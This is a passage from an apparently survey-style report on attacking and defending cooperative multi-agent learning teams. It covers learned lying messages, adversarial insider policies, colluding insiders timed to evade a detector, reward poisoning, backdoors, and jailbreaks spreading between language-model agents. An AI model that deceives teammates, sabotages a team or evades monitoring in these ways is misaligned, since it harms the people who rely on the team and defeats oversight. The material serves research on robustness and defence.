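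| Task | Original team | Others, selfish agent silent | Others, selfish agent sending | Selfish agent, silent | Selfish agent, sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 67.1 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 45.5 | 103.7 |
| Divided coverage | 52.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 27.6 | 90.9 |
| Path planning | 29.1 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 17.8 | 37.7 |

How much a selfish agent's lies reduce the team's total return can depend on the task. In the coverage tasks, the lies mostly moved reward from the honest agents to the liar. The six agents' total return on the undivided map was about 339 when the selfish agent was silent and 332 when it lied, and on the divided map it was about 265 in both cases. In path planning, lying reduced the total from about 438 to 171.

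To find out what the messages contained, the researchers trained another network to reconstruct a sender's observation from its message. The honest agents' messages matched what they had seen, but the network reconstructed false maps from the selfish agent's messages. The honest agents' estimates of the covered area also became wrong. When the agents had no resource to compete for, the selfish agent's messages made no difference to performance.

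When the team trained further alongside the selfish agent, its members' returns rose to 60.8, 50.8 and 27.1 on the three tasks, close to their original levels. But the team had adapted only to that agent's way of lying, and a selfish agent may find new ways to mislead it.

*Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) tested an adaptive attacker. The compromised member keeps acting normally while a separate network adds a harmful vector to its messages. The attacker is trained against the team and penalised for moving a message far from the original. In a hunting task with three predators that communicate through CommNet, random changes to messages had no obvious effect, but the trained attacker reduced the team's return by 40% in one version of the task and 33% in another.

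The researchers then trained a filter to pick out suspicious messages and reconstruct the originals, using labels that marked the malicious messages. The filter brought the team's return back towards normal. When they froze the filter and retrained the attacker against it, the return fell again, by around 30% and 20%. Training a varied set of attackers and filters against each other improved the defence modestly. In the two versions of the hunting task, the team's expected return under attack rose from 40.74 to 41.75 and from 31.91 to 35.38. *BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) instead uses the pattern of learned communication to detect which member is compromised.

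### Choosing which message to change

Earlier attackers either fixed their target messages in advance or attacked teams too small to offer a choice of targets. In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen and colleagues asked what an attacker gains by choosing its targets. Their attacker has access to the victims' weights and alters messages in transit. At each step it attacks, it changes some of the messages that reach one member, moving each by a distance of at most 1. They compared attacks on roughly a quarter, half and three quarters of the steps in a run.

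The attacker first needs a loss, a formula that measures progress towards a bad decision. It computes how fast the loss changes with each number in each message, and scores the message from member $j$ to member $i$ by adding up the sizes of these rates:

$$P(i,j) = \sum_{\ell} \left| J_{i,j,\ell} \right|.$$

Here $J_{i,j,\ell}$ is the rate for the $\ell$-th number in the message. A message with rates of 0.2 and −0.1 scores 0.3, and one with rates of 0.6 and −0.5 scores 1.1, so the attacker prefers the second. The attacker picks the member whose highest-scoring messages have the largest total, and attacks only when this total passes a threshold. It then uses projected gradient descent to design the change.

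Standen and colleagues tried three loss functions for the attack. The usual loss only makes the victim's preferred action less likely. Their "maximum" loss pushes the victim towards the action it rates worst. Their "weighted" loss pushes it towards every inferior action, with more weight on the worse ones, which trades some harm for a better chance of changing the victim's decision.

They compared these attacks with six earlier rules for timing attacks on single agents. These rules also chose the victim, but the attacker picked messages at random and used the usual loss. The tests covered a navigation game and two hunting games with three agents each, a small road junction with up to five cars, and a larger road network with up to 20. The table shows the reward of teams that share their observations when about three quarters of the steps are attacked. Lower numbers mean more damage.

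| Task | No attack | Maximum loss | Weighted loss | Best earlier rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 1.56 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Hunting on a grid | 42.4 | 31.4 | 31.5 | 32.7 |
| Hunting with diagonal moves | 35.6 | 19.4 | 17.1 | 19.8 |
| Small road junction | −1.33 | −18.30 | −18.09 | −16.64 |
| Large road network | −28.2 | −177.6 | −190.4 | −261.1 |

The new attacks usually did slightly more damage than the best earlier rule. On the large road network they did much less, except when they attacked half the steps. At that rate, rewards were −218.4 and −210.6 under the new attacks and −188.7 under the earlier rule, and the maximum-loss attack raised collisions per run from 0.14 to 18.

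As with observation attacks, changing a decision often did no harm. In the large road network, one earlier rule changed the victim's action on every step it attacked, yet collisions rose only from 0.14 to 0.17. The choice of loss also mattered there. With the new selection method and three quarters of the steps under attack, the reward was −31.2 with the usual loss and −177.6 with the maximum loss. Cars in this task can only stop or go, so both losses push a car towards the same alternative. The difference probably comes from which cars the attacker chooses under each loss, and when.

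Using scores to choose which messages to attack did about as much damage as choosing at random, or more, in 29 of 30 scenarios, which combined two communication methods, five tasks and three attack rates. In many of the 29, the damage was about the same. The complete method improved on the earlier rules in half of the scenarios. Some attacks helped the team. In navigation, the maximum-loss attack on a quarter of the steps raised the reward from 1.56 to 1.98, which the researchers take as a sign that they had not trained the team as well as they assumed.

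The second communication method, RIAL, in which members learn to choose from a small set of messages, was much harder to attack. With three quarters of the steps under attack on the large road network, the two new attacks lowered the reward only slightly, from −25.8 to −26.1 and −27.1. In diagonal hunting, the maximum-loss attack lowered the reward from 35.5 to 29.7, but the predators still caught as many prey and just took longer.

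None of the tests included a defence, but a simple one suggested by Standen and colleagues might have made RIAL even safer. It replaces any invalid message with the nearest valid one. Their RIAL messages are pairs such as (1, 1) and (1, −1), at least 2 apart, so a change of length 1 can move a message at most halfway to another valid one. Correction would undo nearly every change their attacker could make, and the attacker would have to substitute a different valid message. Integrity protection would stop this attack on either communication method, unless the attacker had compromised a member.

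### Means, medians and a lone witness

A lying member passes these checks, so the receiver has to compare that member's message with what others report. Suppose five robots report the distance from a loading dock to an obstacle as 9, 10, 10, 11 and 100 metres, and the 100 is forged. The mean is 28 metres, but the median, the middle value in order, is 10. If the liar had sent a million, the mean would be 200,008 and the median still 10. As long as fewer than half the reports are false, the median stays within the range of the honest ones.

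An altered message generally does less damage when agents also receive more honest ones. In *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied agents that share features from inside their neural networks. They found that one altered message could look normal and still severely degrade performance, but its effect weakened as the number of honest agents grew.

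One false report can still move the median within the range of the honest reports. If the honest reports are 8, 9, 11 and 12, a low fifth report makes the median 9 and a high one makes it 11. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar bias in filters that discard extreme values from the network parameters members exchange during training.

The median fails when only one robot can see the obstacle. Suppose that robot truthfully reports 10 metres, while the other four see open floor and report their sensors' maximum of 50. The median is 50, so the team ignores the only correct report. If the four robots without a view stay silent instead, the median is whatever the remaining robot sends, even if it is false. Comparing reports therefore protects a team least when one member knows something the others don't, which is also when the team gains most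 from communication.

### What Byzantine agreement promises

A liar can also send different reports to different members. Suppose the honest robots report distances of 8, 9, 11 and 12, and the liar sends 0 to one robot and 100 to another. The first robot computes a median of 9 and the second a median of 11, so they act on different distances.

Lamport and colleagues studied this problem in their 1982 work on Byzantine agreement, which Schroeder de Witt counts among the foundations of distributed security. A solution must ensure that all honest parties settle on the same value and that, if the sender is honest, this value is the one it sent. Without signatures, a group that may contain $f$ liars needs at least $3f+1$ parties to guarantee this.

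Without signatures, three parties are too few to guarantee agreement if one of them lies. Suppose A tells B to lift, and C tells B that A said to wait. B cannot tell whether A gave two different orders or C is misquoting A. If there is a fourth party, D, then B, C and D can tell one another what they heard from A and follow the majority. If A gave them different orders, they all compare the same three reports and reach the same decision. If one of them misquotes A, the two true reports are the majority. With signatures, C cannot misquote A without being detected, and agreement is possible with any number of liars.

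This bound assumes that messages arrive on time and that receivers know who sent them. Even then, the protocol guarantees a learning team only consistency. If a hijacked robot tells everyone that the floor is clear, everyone receives "clear", whether or not it is true. Andam and colleagues split teams by distorting their sensors. Contradictory messages could split a team in a similar way, and the protocol would prevent that. It does not guarantee any level of return, and it requires extra rounds of messages, which fast-moving robots may not have time for.

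### Deciding from many subsets

Sun and colleagues instead offer a guarantee about a member's actions. In a team of $N$, a member receives $N-1$ messages, and the attacker may rewrite up to $C$ of them in any way, as long as $C$ is less than half of $N-1$. During training, the member learns to act on $k$ randomly chosen messages at a time. After deployment, it runs its policy once on every possible subset of $k$ messages. It then takes the most common action if its actions are discrete, such as "lift" or "wait", or the median if they are continuous, such as a speed.

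For continuous actions, the guarantee holds when subsets made up entirely of honest messages are in the majority:

$$\binom{N-1-C}{k} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

In a team of ten with $k = 2$, the nine messages form 36 pairs. If two messages are false, 21 pairs contain no false message and the condition holds. If three are false, only 15 do and the condition fails. With $k = 3$, it fails with two false messages, because only 35 of the 84 triples are free of them. With $k = 1$, it always holds because the liars are in a minority.

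For discrete actions, the winner must receive more votes than the number of subsets that contain a false message. In the example with two false messages and $k = 2$, the winner needs more than 15 votes, so at least one honest pair must have voted for it. The member can check this at every step once its designers have assumed a value for $C$.

If the condition holds throughout a run with discrete actions, the member earns at least as much as its policy would in its worst run on random honest subsets, though that may still be a poor result. With continuous actions, each part of the action is guaranteed to lie between the lowest and highest values the policy would choose from honest subsets. Sun and colleagues give the example of driving speed, where 45 miles per hour should be safe if honest messages support 40 and 50. The guarantee is less useful for steering, because if honest messages support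 passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, it also allows driving straight at the obstacle.

The defence requires extra computation, 36 runs of the policy per decision in the example. Larger teams can sample some of the subsets, but the guarantee then holds only with high probability. Each vote also draws on only $k$ messages, so it can miss important information. If one robot in the team of ten sees an obstacle and warns another, the warning appears in only 8 of the receiving robot's 36 pairs of messages. The other 28 pairs can produce votes to drive on, and the guarantee still holds because some of those pairs contain only genuine messages. Sun and colleagues designed the method for messages with overlapping information, so a warning from only one robot can still be outvoted.

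The method worked well where messages did overlap. Sun and colleagues tested it on nine agents gathering food and on ten distributors restocking three products for 300 buyers. With $k = 2$ and one or two false messages, the victim's reward stayed close to its level without an attack. With three false messages, more than the guarantee covers, the victim still earned more than an undefended member. Against attackers that had learned to minimise its reward, an undefended member sometimes did worse than one that never communicated, so ignoring messages is a useful baseline for judging any defence.

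### Teams of language-model agents

Agents built on language models can receive both messages and instructions as ordinary text, so a message can change an agent's goals as well as its beliefs. Schroeder de Witt warns that jailbreaks, inputs that make a model abandon its rules, can spread from one agent to another, citing 2025 work by Peigné and colleagues. He considers the trade-off between security and performance still unknown for agents that interact freely, especially in natural language. A signature can prove which agent wrote a message, but not whether the recipient should obey it. An agent can't take the median of text messages, but it could choose an action based on each of several subsets of the messages, then vote over those actions. It would have to start each vote with a clean memory, because a malicious instruction left over from an earlier message could influence every subset.

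## What can an insider who controls one member do?

An insider can harm the team through actions open to any member, such as leaving a fight or arriving late at a shelf, without distorting sensor readings or forging messages. An adversarial policy is a learned way of acting that makes other agents fail. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues introduced the idea in 2019 for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and Li and colleagues later adapted it to cooperative teams.

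Honest members that have stopped learning are in effect part of the insider's environment. Suppose the insider takes action $a^\alpha$ in state $s$, and the honest members together take actions $\mathbf{a}^\nu$ with probability $\pi^\nu(\mathbf{a}^\nu \mid s)$. The chance that the next state is $s'$ is then

$$P(s' \mid s, a^\alpha) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}^\nu} \pi^\nu(\mathbf{a}^\nu \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a^\alpha, \mathbf{a}^\nu).$$

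This is a simplification, since real members react to what each has observed, not to the full state. But as long as $\pi^\nu$ stays fixed, $P$ does too, and the insider can use any standard single-agent algorithm. The insider's reward is the team's loss, often the team's reward with the sign reversed. Because the honest members can't adapt, an attack that works once will keep working.

### Two sources of damage

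When two robots must lift a shelf together, an insider that controls one of them can keep the shelf on the floor by not moving that robot. No other behaviour could lower the return further.

Now suppose there is a third robot, and any two of the three can lift the shelf. If the insider stands in a corner, the honest robots lift the shelf on their own. To do harm, the insider has to change what they do. It could stand at the shelf beside one honest robot, so that the other sees two robots there and leaves for another job. The insider then refuses to lift.

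A team can therefore lose return because it lacks a member's contribution, and also because the insider turns the honest members against their own goal. If $J$ is the team's expected return, the total damage is

$$J_{\text{normal}} - J_{\text{insider}} = (J_{\text{normal}} - J_{\text{idle}}) + (J_{\text{idle}} - J_{\text{insider}}).$$

The first bracket is how much the team loses when one member does nothing, and the second is how much more it loses when the insider acts with a purpose.

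The StarCraft experiment by Lin and colleagues shows how large the first part can be. It had no idle member for comparison, but a member that acted at random cut the team's win rate to 3.4%, and one that followed a learned policy cut it to zero. Looking only at the second result, a reader would attribute to the insider's learning damage that needed almost no learning. The win rate is also a poor measure of the difference between the two policies, because the random member left the team only 3.4 percentage points to lose.

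Every result about an insider needs a baseline, such as a member that acts at random, a member that does nothing, or a team with that member removed. A random member may get in its teammates' way. An idle one won't, though in a battle it still draws enemy fire. Removing the member shows how well the others cope alone, but it also puts them in a situation they may never have met in training. If several of these baselines do nearly as much harm as the insider, the team's weakness is that it can't spare a member.

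### Adversarial minority influence

Li and colleagues designed adversarial minority influence to produce the second kind of damage. The method trains one insider to push the honest members towards actions that are bad for the team. The name comes from social psychology, where minority influence means that a small group persuades a majority to adopt its view.

The attacker first trains a network to predict each honest member's next action from the current state and all members' current actions. It needs this network because it has no access to the honest members' policies.

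Next, it needs a measure of influence. A common choice is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Uncertainty is measured by entropy, written $H$, which is zero for a certain outcome and one bit for a fair coin toss. If $a_i'$ is honest member $i$'s next action, its mutual information with the insider's action is

$$I(a^\alpha; a_i') = H(a_i' \mid s, \mathbf{a}^\nu) - H(a_i' \mid s, \mathbf{a}^\nu, a^\alpha).$$

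The first term is the uncertainty about the honest member's next action when the insider's action is unknown, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once the insider's action is known.

Suppose an honest robot goes to shelf A half the time and to shelf B half the time. An insider might steer it, so that the robot goes to A when the insider steps left and to B when the insider steps right. Or the insider might notice which way the robot is already heading and step the same way. In both cases you can tell from the insider's step where the robot will go, so the mutual information between the step and the robot's destination is one bit, even though the insider influences the robot only in the first case.

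Li and colleagues argue that an insider rewarded for mutual information will tend to follow the others in this way, because its policy can change and theirs can't. They attribute this to the second term, which rewards the insider for making its actions predict the honest members' actions, so they drop it. Their experiments support this choice. Insiders rewarded for full mutual information often did less damage than insiders with no reward for influence, and the damage fell further as the weight on mutual information increased.

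The remaining term rewards the insider for making an honest member's behaviour as unpredictable as possible, averaged over the insider's own possible actions. Maximising it means bringing that behaviour close to a uniform random choice. Random behaviour isn't usually the worst a member can do, so Li and colleagues replace the uniform distribution with a specific harmful target action. The insider's reward then increases as the honest member's predicted behaviour moves closer to that target.

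For example, suppose a robot goes left with probability 0.7, goes right with probability 0.2 and waits with probability 0.1, and the attacker wants it to wait. The distance from this target is the sum of the absolute differences between these probabilities and the target probabilities of 0, 0 and 1, which is 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.8. If the insider's behavior changes the robot's probabilities to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, the distance falls to 1.2, and the insider's influence reward rises from −1.8 to −1.2.

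A second learner sees the full state and chooses a target action for each honest member, but takes no actions in the environment. It gets the same reward for damage as the insider, so it learns by trial and error which targets lead to the team's failure. It also adapts to what the insider can achieve. In one StarCraft battle, it chose specific targets for two units that the insider could influence strongly, and more varied targets for a third that was harder to influence. Li and colleagues interpret the varied targets as an attempt only to keep the third unit from its best action.

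The insider's total reward at each step is

$$r^{\text{total}} = r^\alpha + \lambda I^\alpha,$$

where $r^\alpha$ measures the damage to the team, $I^\alpha$ is the influence reward summed over the honest members, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. With $\lambda = 0$, the method reduces to the plain adversarial policy from two-player games. A larger weight didn't always help. Among the values tested, the best was 0.1 in a StarCraft battle and 1 in a task where six members each move one joint of a simulated running robot. After training, the attacker discards the prediction network and the second learner, and the insider acts on its own observations.

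### Twelve simulated tasks and ten robots

Li and colleagues tested adversarial minority influence on teams trained with MAPPO, always with the first member as the insider. Six tasks were StarCraft battles, and in the other six the members shared control of a simulated robot's joints. They compared it with the plain adversarial policy, two refinements from two-player games, and an observation attack that they adapted to control the insider's actions directly. It did the most damage in ten of the twelve tasks.

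In a battle of ten marines against eleven, they also examined how the insider caused the damage. It drew some teammates off course, so the team reached the enemy in two groups, and the first met the full enemy force while the second was still out of range. The marines also spread their fire over many enemies instead of killing them one at a time. This goes beyond the simple desertion that Lin and colleagues mostly saw, although their insider also sometimes lured teammates away.

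The physical test used ten e-puck2 robots, which started scattered around an indoor arena and had to gather in one place. Li and colleagues trained the attackers in simulation, then ran each attack ten times on the real robots. With their method, adversarial minority influence, the insider scored 5.43 more points on average than with the best of the other attacks, and the difference was statistically significant against each of them. Under the other attacks, the insider drove away and the honest robots gathered as usual, but under adversarial minority influence, one honest robot left the group and joined the insider.

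The insider earned much of its reward in this test by driving away from the other robots. The reward grows with the distances between all ten robots. An insider that leaves alone separates nine pairs of robots. If one honest robot goes with it, 16 pairs are separated, so the insider's influence accounts for at most seven of them. The behaviour is good evidence that an insider can mislead a real robot, but the other eight robots still completed the task among themselves.

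Li and colleagues compared their method only with other attacks, not with an insider that acts at random, stays idle or is missing. The results therefore show which attack is strongest, but not how much of its damage comes from influencing the other members. This matters most in the joint-control tasks, where one badly controlled joint can slow the whole robot even if the other members do everything right.

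Attackers outside the team provide a cleaner test of influence, because the team does not lose a member's contribution when they misbehave. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that such attackers reduced win rates by 87% on the StarCraft map 8m and 96% on the map MMM. The attackers were bystanders in the battle and were trained with rewards for damage to the victims and for delay. An agent's behaviour can therefore do severe harm even when the team does not rely on its help.

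### What "black-box" leaves out

Li and colleagues call their attack black-box because the attacker has no access to the honest members' weights. Once deployed, the insider can use only its own observations and can't choose which member to control.

The attacker has far more access during training. It needs to see the state, the reward and every member's actions. Most importantly, the honest members have to respond to the insider repeatedly while it learns. In the simulated tasks, the attacker ran 32 copies of the environment in parallel.

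Practising an attack on a working team would spoil many runs, and the team's operator would probably notice. The realistic alternative is to practise in a simulator that includes copies of the honest members. Someone who can run those policies on their own computer will usually have the weights too, unless the manufacturer has locked them inside a device. An attacker without copies could train a substitute team, but Andam and colleagues list the ability to train surrogate policies, along with access to weights, among the optimistic assumptions of earlier attacks.

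The test with physical robots addresses only part of this objection. It showed that an attack learned in a simulator can still work on physical robots. But the insider had trained against the honest robots' own policies, so the test provides little evidence about attacks on a team whose policies the attacker can only approximate.

### An insider that acts at random

*Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2022) tests four attacks in which the attacker takes over one member, for example by hijacking its network connection, and replaces its actions on a chosen share of the steps. One of the four is a random attack, which serves as a baseline for the other three.

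The random attack replaces the member's actions with random ones at random steps. The strategically timed attack replaces an action when the member's own policy strongly prefers it over the others, on the assumption that the choice matters most then. The other two attacks use reinforcement learning. The counterfactual attack is trained to change what the other members do next as much as possible, and the zero-sum attack is trained to minimise the team's reward.

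Liu and colleagues ran each attack in a white-box and a black-box version. The white-box attacker knows every policy, the reward function and how the state changes. The black-box attacker first watches the team and records states and actions. It uses these recordings to infer a reward that would explain the members' behaviour, train imitations of their policies and build a model of the environment. It prepares its attack against this reconstruction, so it needs less practice on the real team than Li and colleagues' attacker, but it must still be able to see the state and everyone's actions.

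They tested the attacks on three small tasks. In cooperative navigation, three members trained with MADDPG try to cover three landmarks. In physical deception, two members, also trained with MADDPG, must reach a target landmark without revealing to an opponent which of two landmarks is the target. The third task is a StarCraft battle of three marines against three, in which the team is trained with QMIX. The strategically timed attack, used on every step, reduced the team's reward by 33% in navigation, by 85% to 87% in deception and by 84% to 89.6% in StarCraft. The table gives more direct measures of performance for the white-box attacks.

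| Task and measure | Steps attacked | Random | Strategically timed | Counterfactual | Zero-sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, landmarks covered (1.61 without attack) | 25% | 1.31 | 1.31 | 1.01 | 1.10 |
| | 100% | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Deception, distance from target (0.16 without attack) | 25% | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| | 100% | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| StarCraft, games won (95.5% without attack) | 25% | 32% | 18% | 19% | 21% |
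| | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the attacker controlled every step, random actions did about as much harm as any other attack in navigation and StarCraft. In deception, where a larger distance means more damage, random actions did more harm than either attack that used reinforcement learning, and only the strategically timed attack did more. Its lead over random actions must come from the actions it substitutes. Liu and colleagues attribute the attack's strength to its timing, but timing can't explain this lead because both attacks acted on every step.

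The attacker's strategy mattered more when it attacked on only a quarter of the steps. In navigation, the random attack left 1.31 landmarks covered and the counterfactual attack left 1.01. In StarCraft, the team won 32% of its games under the random attack and between 18% and 21% under the others. So in tasks like these, an insider that can misbehave all the time hardly needs a strategy, but one that has to behave normally most of the time can gain a good deal from choosing when and how to misbehave.

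Black-box attacks were about as harmful as white-box ones when the insider attacked at every step. When it attacked at only a quarter of the steps in StarCraft, the team won 21% of its games under the white-box zero-sum attack but 53% under the black-box version. Liu and colleagues suspect that the imitated policies are unreliable in situations that the real members never reached while the attacker was watching, and an attack soon creates such situations.

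The navigation figures also suggest that a member acting at random disrupts the honest members as well as failing to contribute. As a rough estimate, if all three members contributed equally to the 1.61 landmarks, the two honest ones should still cover about 1.07 when the third is useless. They covered only 0.50 when it acted at random. Under the counterfactual attack, the insider sometimes left a landmark just as a teammate was reaching another one, and the teammate then stood between two empty landmarks until the end of the run.

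### Several insiders who collude

An attacker who gets into one machine may get into several. In *CAMA*, Niu, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied whether two to four insiders do more harm when they work together than when each acts alone. They describe three forms of collusion.

In the collective form, the insiders attack at every step. A transformer, a type of neural network that can relate many inputs to one another, combines their observations into a shared summary. Each insider then uses this summary and its own observation to choose its action.

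In the disguised form, the insiders also decide when to attack. Another network uses the shared information to predict how much the situation is about to change in the attackers' favour. If the group's average prediction passes a threshold, all the insiders attack. Otherwise they all follow the team's normal policy.

In the spied form, each insider compares its own prediction with the threshold. Insiders whose predictions fall below it behave normally and spy for the rest by passing on what they see, while those whose predictions are above it attack. An insider can change roles from one step to the next.

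Niu and colleagues score an attack by $\alpha D + \beta S - \gamma C$, where $D$ is the damage to the team's return, $S$ is stealth, $C$ is the cost of attacking, and the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ reflect how much the attacker cares about each. They prove that pooling observations can't reduce the greatest damage the insiders could do, since an insider can always ignore the extra information. They also prove that the spied form scores at least as well as the disguised form, which scores at least as well as the collective form. But these results assume that insiders hold back exactly when attacking would lower the score. The insiders in the experiments instead use a predicted change in value and a fixed threshold, so the proofs don't guarantee how they will perform.

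Niu and colleagues trained teams with MAPPO on four StarCraft maps and replaced some members with insiders. They compared the colluding insiders with five existing methods in which each insider acted alone on its own observations, including adversarial minority influence. The table shows the insiders' average reward, which is higher when they do more damage. The column for independent insiders gives the best result from the five methods in each case.

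| Map | Insiders | Independent (best) | Collective | Disguised | Spied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1c3s6z_vs_1c3s5z | 2 | 16.39 | 17.31 | 17.11 | 16.96 |
| | 3 | 18.28 | 18.70 | 18.51 | 18.29 |
| | 4 | 18.24 | 19.41 | 18.93 | 18.57 |
| 8m | 2 | 13.29 | 13.68 | 13.44 | 13.38 |
| | 3 | 15.49 | 15.58 | 15.34 | 13.95 |
| | 4 | 16.86 | 17.07 | 16.79 | 16.37 |
| MMM | 2 | 15.51 | 15.66 | 15.27 | 15.16 |
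| | 3 | 17.75 | 18.01 | 17.10 | 17.01 |
| | 4 | 19.14 | 19.16 | 18.91 | 18.62 |
| 1c3s5z | 2 | 16.02 | 17.05 | 16.87 | 16.68 |
| | 3 | 17.43 | 18.17 | 17.31 | 17.12 |
| | 4 | 18.59 | 18.87 | 18.47 | 17.43 |

The collective form did the most damage in all twelve cases, but its lead over the best independent method ranged from about 0.1% to 6.5%. The lead was largest on the two maps with the most varied mix of units. The disguised and spied forms each did less damage than the best independent method in seven of the twelve cases.

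An extra insider usually added more than collusion did. On 8m, a third independent insider raised the reward from 13.29 to 15.49, whereas collusion between two insiders raised it only to 13.68. The exception was 1c3s6z_vs_1c3s5z, where a fourth independent insider added nothing, and under adversarial minority influence the reward fell from 18.28 to 17.64. Niu and colleagues suggest that insiders without a common plan may interfere with one another.

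These comparisons don't include insiders that act at random or stand idle. This matters more than with a single insider because four insiders on 8m make up half the team. The other four units would face eight enemies and would probably lose even if the insiders did nothing. The figures fairly measure how much collusion adds to independent attacks, but not how much worse it is than simply losing several members.

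The disguised and spied forms give up some damage to avoid detection. Niu and colleagues ran a detector that flags members whose actions look unusual and counted the flags insiders received per step. With three insiders on 8m, the collective form drew 1.28 flags per step, the disguised form 1.00 and the spied form 0.96, compared with 1.45 for the independent method with the fewest flags. The spied form drew the fewest flags of any attack in eight of the twelve cases. With two insiders, though, at least one independent method drew fewer flags than the spied form on three of the four maps.

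Niu and colleagues found that the disguised insider did more damage than insiders that attacked about as often but at random times, even though both were flagged a similar number of times. Choosing the right moment therefore helped, which agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that strategy matters most to an insider that attacks only occasionally.

The insiders need their own channel to pool their observations. In the simulator, this channel uses no bandwidth and can't be observed. In a real team, it would use bandwidth, and an operator monitoring the network might notice two robots exchanging data that their task doesn't require. Niu and colleagues include such drawbacks in their formula, but their experiments measure only damage and detection.

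Other researchers have modelled coordination differently. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack that strikes one member and then those that respond to help it, and uses this attack to train more robust teams. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) gives the insiders more information than Niu and colleagues do. Its hidden coalition sees the action planned for every member, honest ones included, before anyone acts, and can then replace its own members' actions. The paper's analysis assumes that one central policy plans for the whole team. In this setting, a fixed plan for each state and time step can do as well as one that includes random choices, because the coalition sees the planned actions in advance and doesn't have to guess them.

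## What can an insider do while the team is still learning?

An attack on a team that has finished training does harm only while it lasts, but if the team is still learning, the harm can outlast the attacker because members adjust their policies to what they experience. Robots that work beside a hijacked partner for a month may keep the behavior they learned from it after that partner is replaced. Learning can also protect the team, since the other robots may learn that one partner never helps lift and stop waiting for it.

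### How an attacker reaches the training

In most experiments, one research group trains the whole team in its own simulator, and nobody else can interfere with the training. Training outside the laboratory can be more open. Robots that keep learning after deployment learn from everything that happens around them, including what a hijacked robot does.

The team's members may also have different owners. In federated learning, each owner trains a copy of the policy on its own data and sends the changes to a server, which combines them into one policy for everybody. The server never sees the data, so it has to judge each contribution by the changes alone. *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an attack on federated learning that is hard to detect when the server combines the copies, because performance on ordinary tasks stays strong.

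Other teams learn from a shared file of recorded runs. *Reward Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) shows that an attacker who edits the rewards in such a file can make a chosen policy look like every member's best option, whatever the others do. Attacking all the members together can require much smaller changes to the rewards than attacking each one separately.

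A company may also pay a contractor to train its team of agents because it lacks the skills, simulator or computers. *BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) names this as one of two ways an attacker could gain access. The other is to join a team with several owners and contribute an agent that has been tampered with.

### Poisoning and backdoors

An attacker can poison the rewards, actions or observations that team members learn from, or the network parameters they exchange. With the two shelf-lifting robots, the attacker could give a reward each time the shelf tips. It could make one robot's motor wait whenever that robot chooses to lift, so that the robot learns that lifting brings no reward. It could also show the robot a shelf that isn't there, or send the robot's partner false network parameters.

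An attacker is somewhat harder to detect while the team is learning, because learners have to try odd actions to find out how well they work. The attack in *Model and Method* exploits this by keeping its changes to members' actions within a budget, so that the other members can't distinguish the changes from ordinary exploration.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears, so until then it doesn't show up in the team's performance the way successful ordinary poisoning does. Attackers usually plant backdoors during training, but *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) describes a 2025 attack that writes one directly into the parameters of a trained policy, without using any data.

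### One member that ignores the average

Some teams have no central trainer, and each member receives a private reward. The goal is to maximise the team's average reward, so each member has to estimate that average without seeing the others' rewards. In consensus-based learning, every member keeps its own estimates of the team's present and future reward. At each step, it corrects these estimates using its own reward, sends them to its neighbours, and replaces them with an average of its own and its neighbours' estimates.

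Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021), in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, asked what happens if one member sends its numbers but never averages. Suppose five members give equal weight to all five values. Four start at 10, and the fifth stays at 0. If the four hold the value $x_t$ after round $t$, then

$$x_{t+1} = \frac{4x_t + 0}{5} = 0.8\,x_t.$$

The four members' values fall to 8, then 6.4, then 5.12, and reach about 1.07 after ten rounds. If the fifth member had averaged too, all five would have settled at 8 after one round. By skipping the averaging step, the insider raises its influence on the result from one fifth to all of it.

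Real members also learn from their own rewards between rounds, which pulls their estimates back. If each honest member moved a tenth of the way back to 10 before every round, the four would settle at about 2.9 instead of 0. If they moved a hundredth of the way, they would settle at about 0.4. The proof by Figura and colleagues requires learning steps that shrink towards zero while the averaging continues at full strength, so the pull fades and the honest members' estimates converge to the insider's.

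The honest members use these estimates to improve their policies, so they end up working towards the insider's objective. The insider doesn't need anyone's weights and can invent rewards for itself. The proof assumes that exactly one insider exists, that it sends the same numbers to all its neighbours, and that every member sees the full state. It covers only estimates built from linear formulas.

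Figura and colleagues also tried the attack with neural networks. Five members moved around a six-by-six grid, each with its own target square. A member's reward fell with its distance from its target and with every collision. After 200 training episodes without an attack, all five reached their targets. When one member skipped the averaging, it reached its target, but the other four did worse and missed theirs. The honest members could help the insider only by staying out of its way, and the estimates they had absorbed gave them no reason to go to their own targets.

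### Discarding extreme values

The usual remedy is a trimmed average, in which each member drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. In the example, the honest members drop the 0 and one of the 10s, and stay at 10. If the team might contain $F$ insiders, each member drops the $F$ highest and $F$ lowest values.

An insider can still shift the result within the honest members' range, as it can with the median of several reports. If the honest members start at 8, 9, 11 and 12, an insider that stays at 0 makes them settle at 9.33 instead of 10.

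Trimming also needs a well-connected network. For example, a network might have two groups of five members, with every member linked to the rest of its group and only one link between the groups. If one group holds the value 10 and the other holds 20, the member at each end of that link drops the value it receives from the other group, because it is the highest or lowest value that member sees. The groups therefore never agree, even though every member reports its value honestly.

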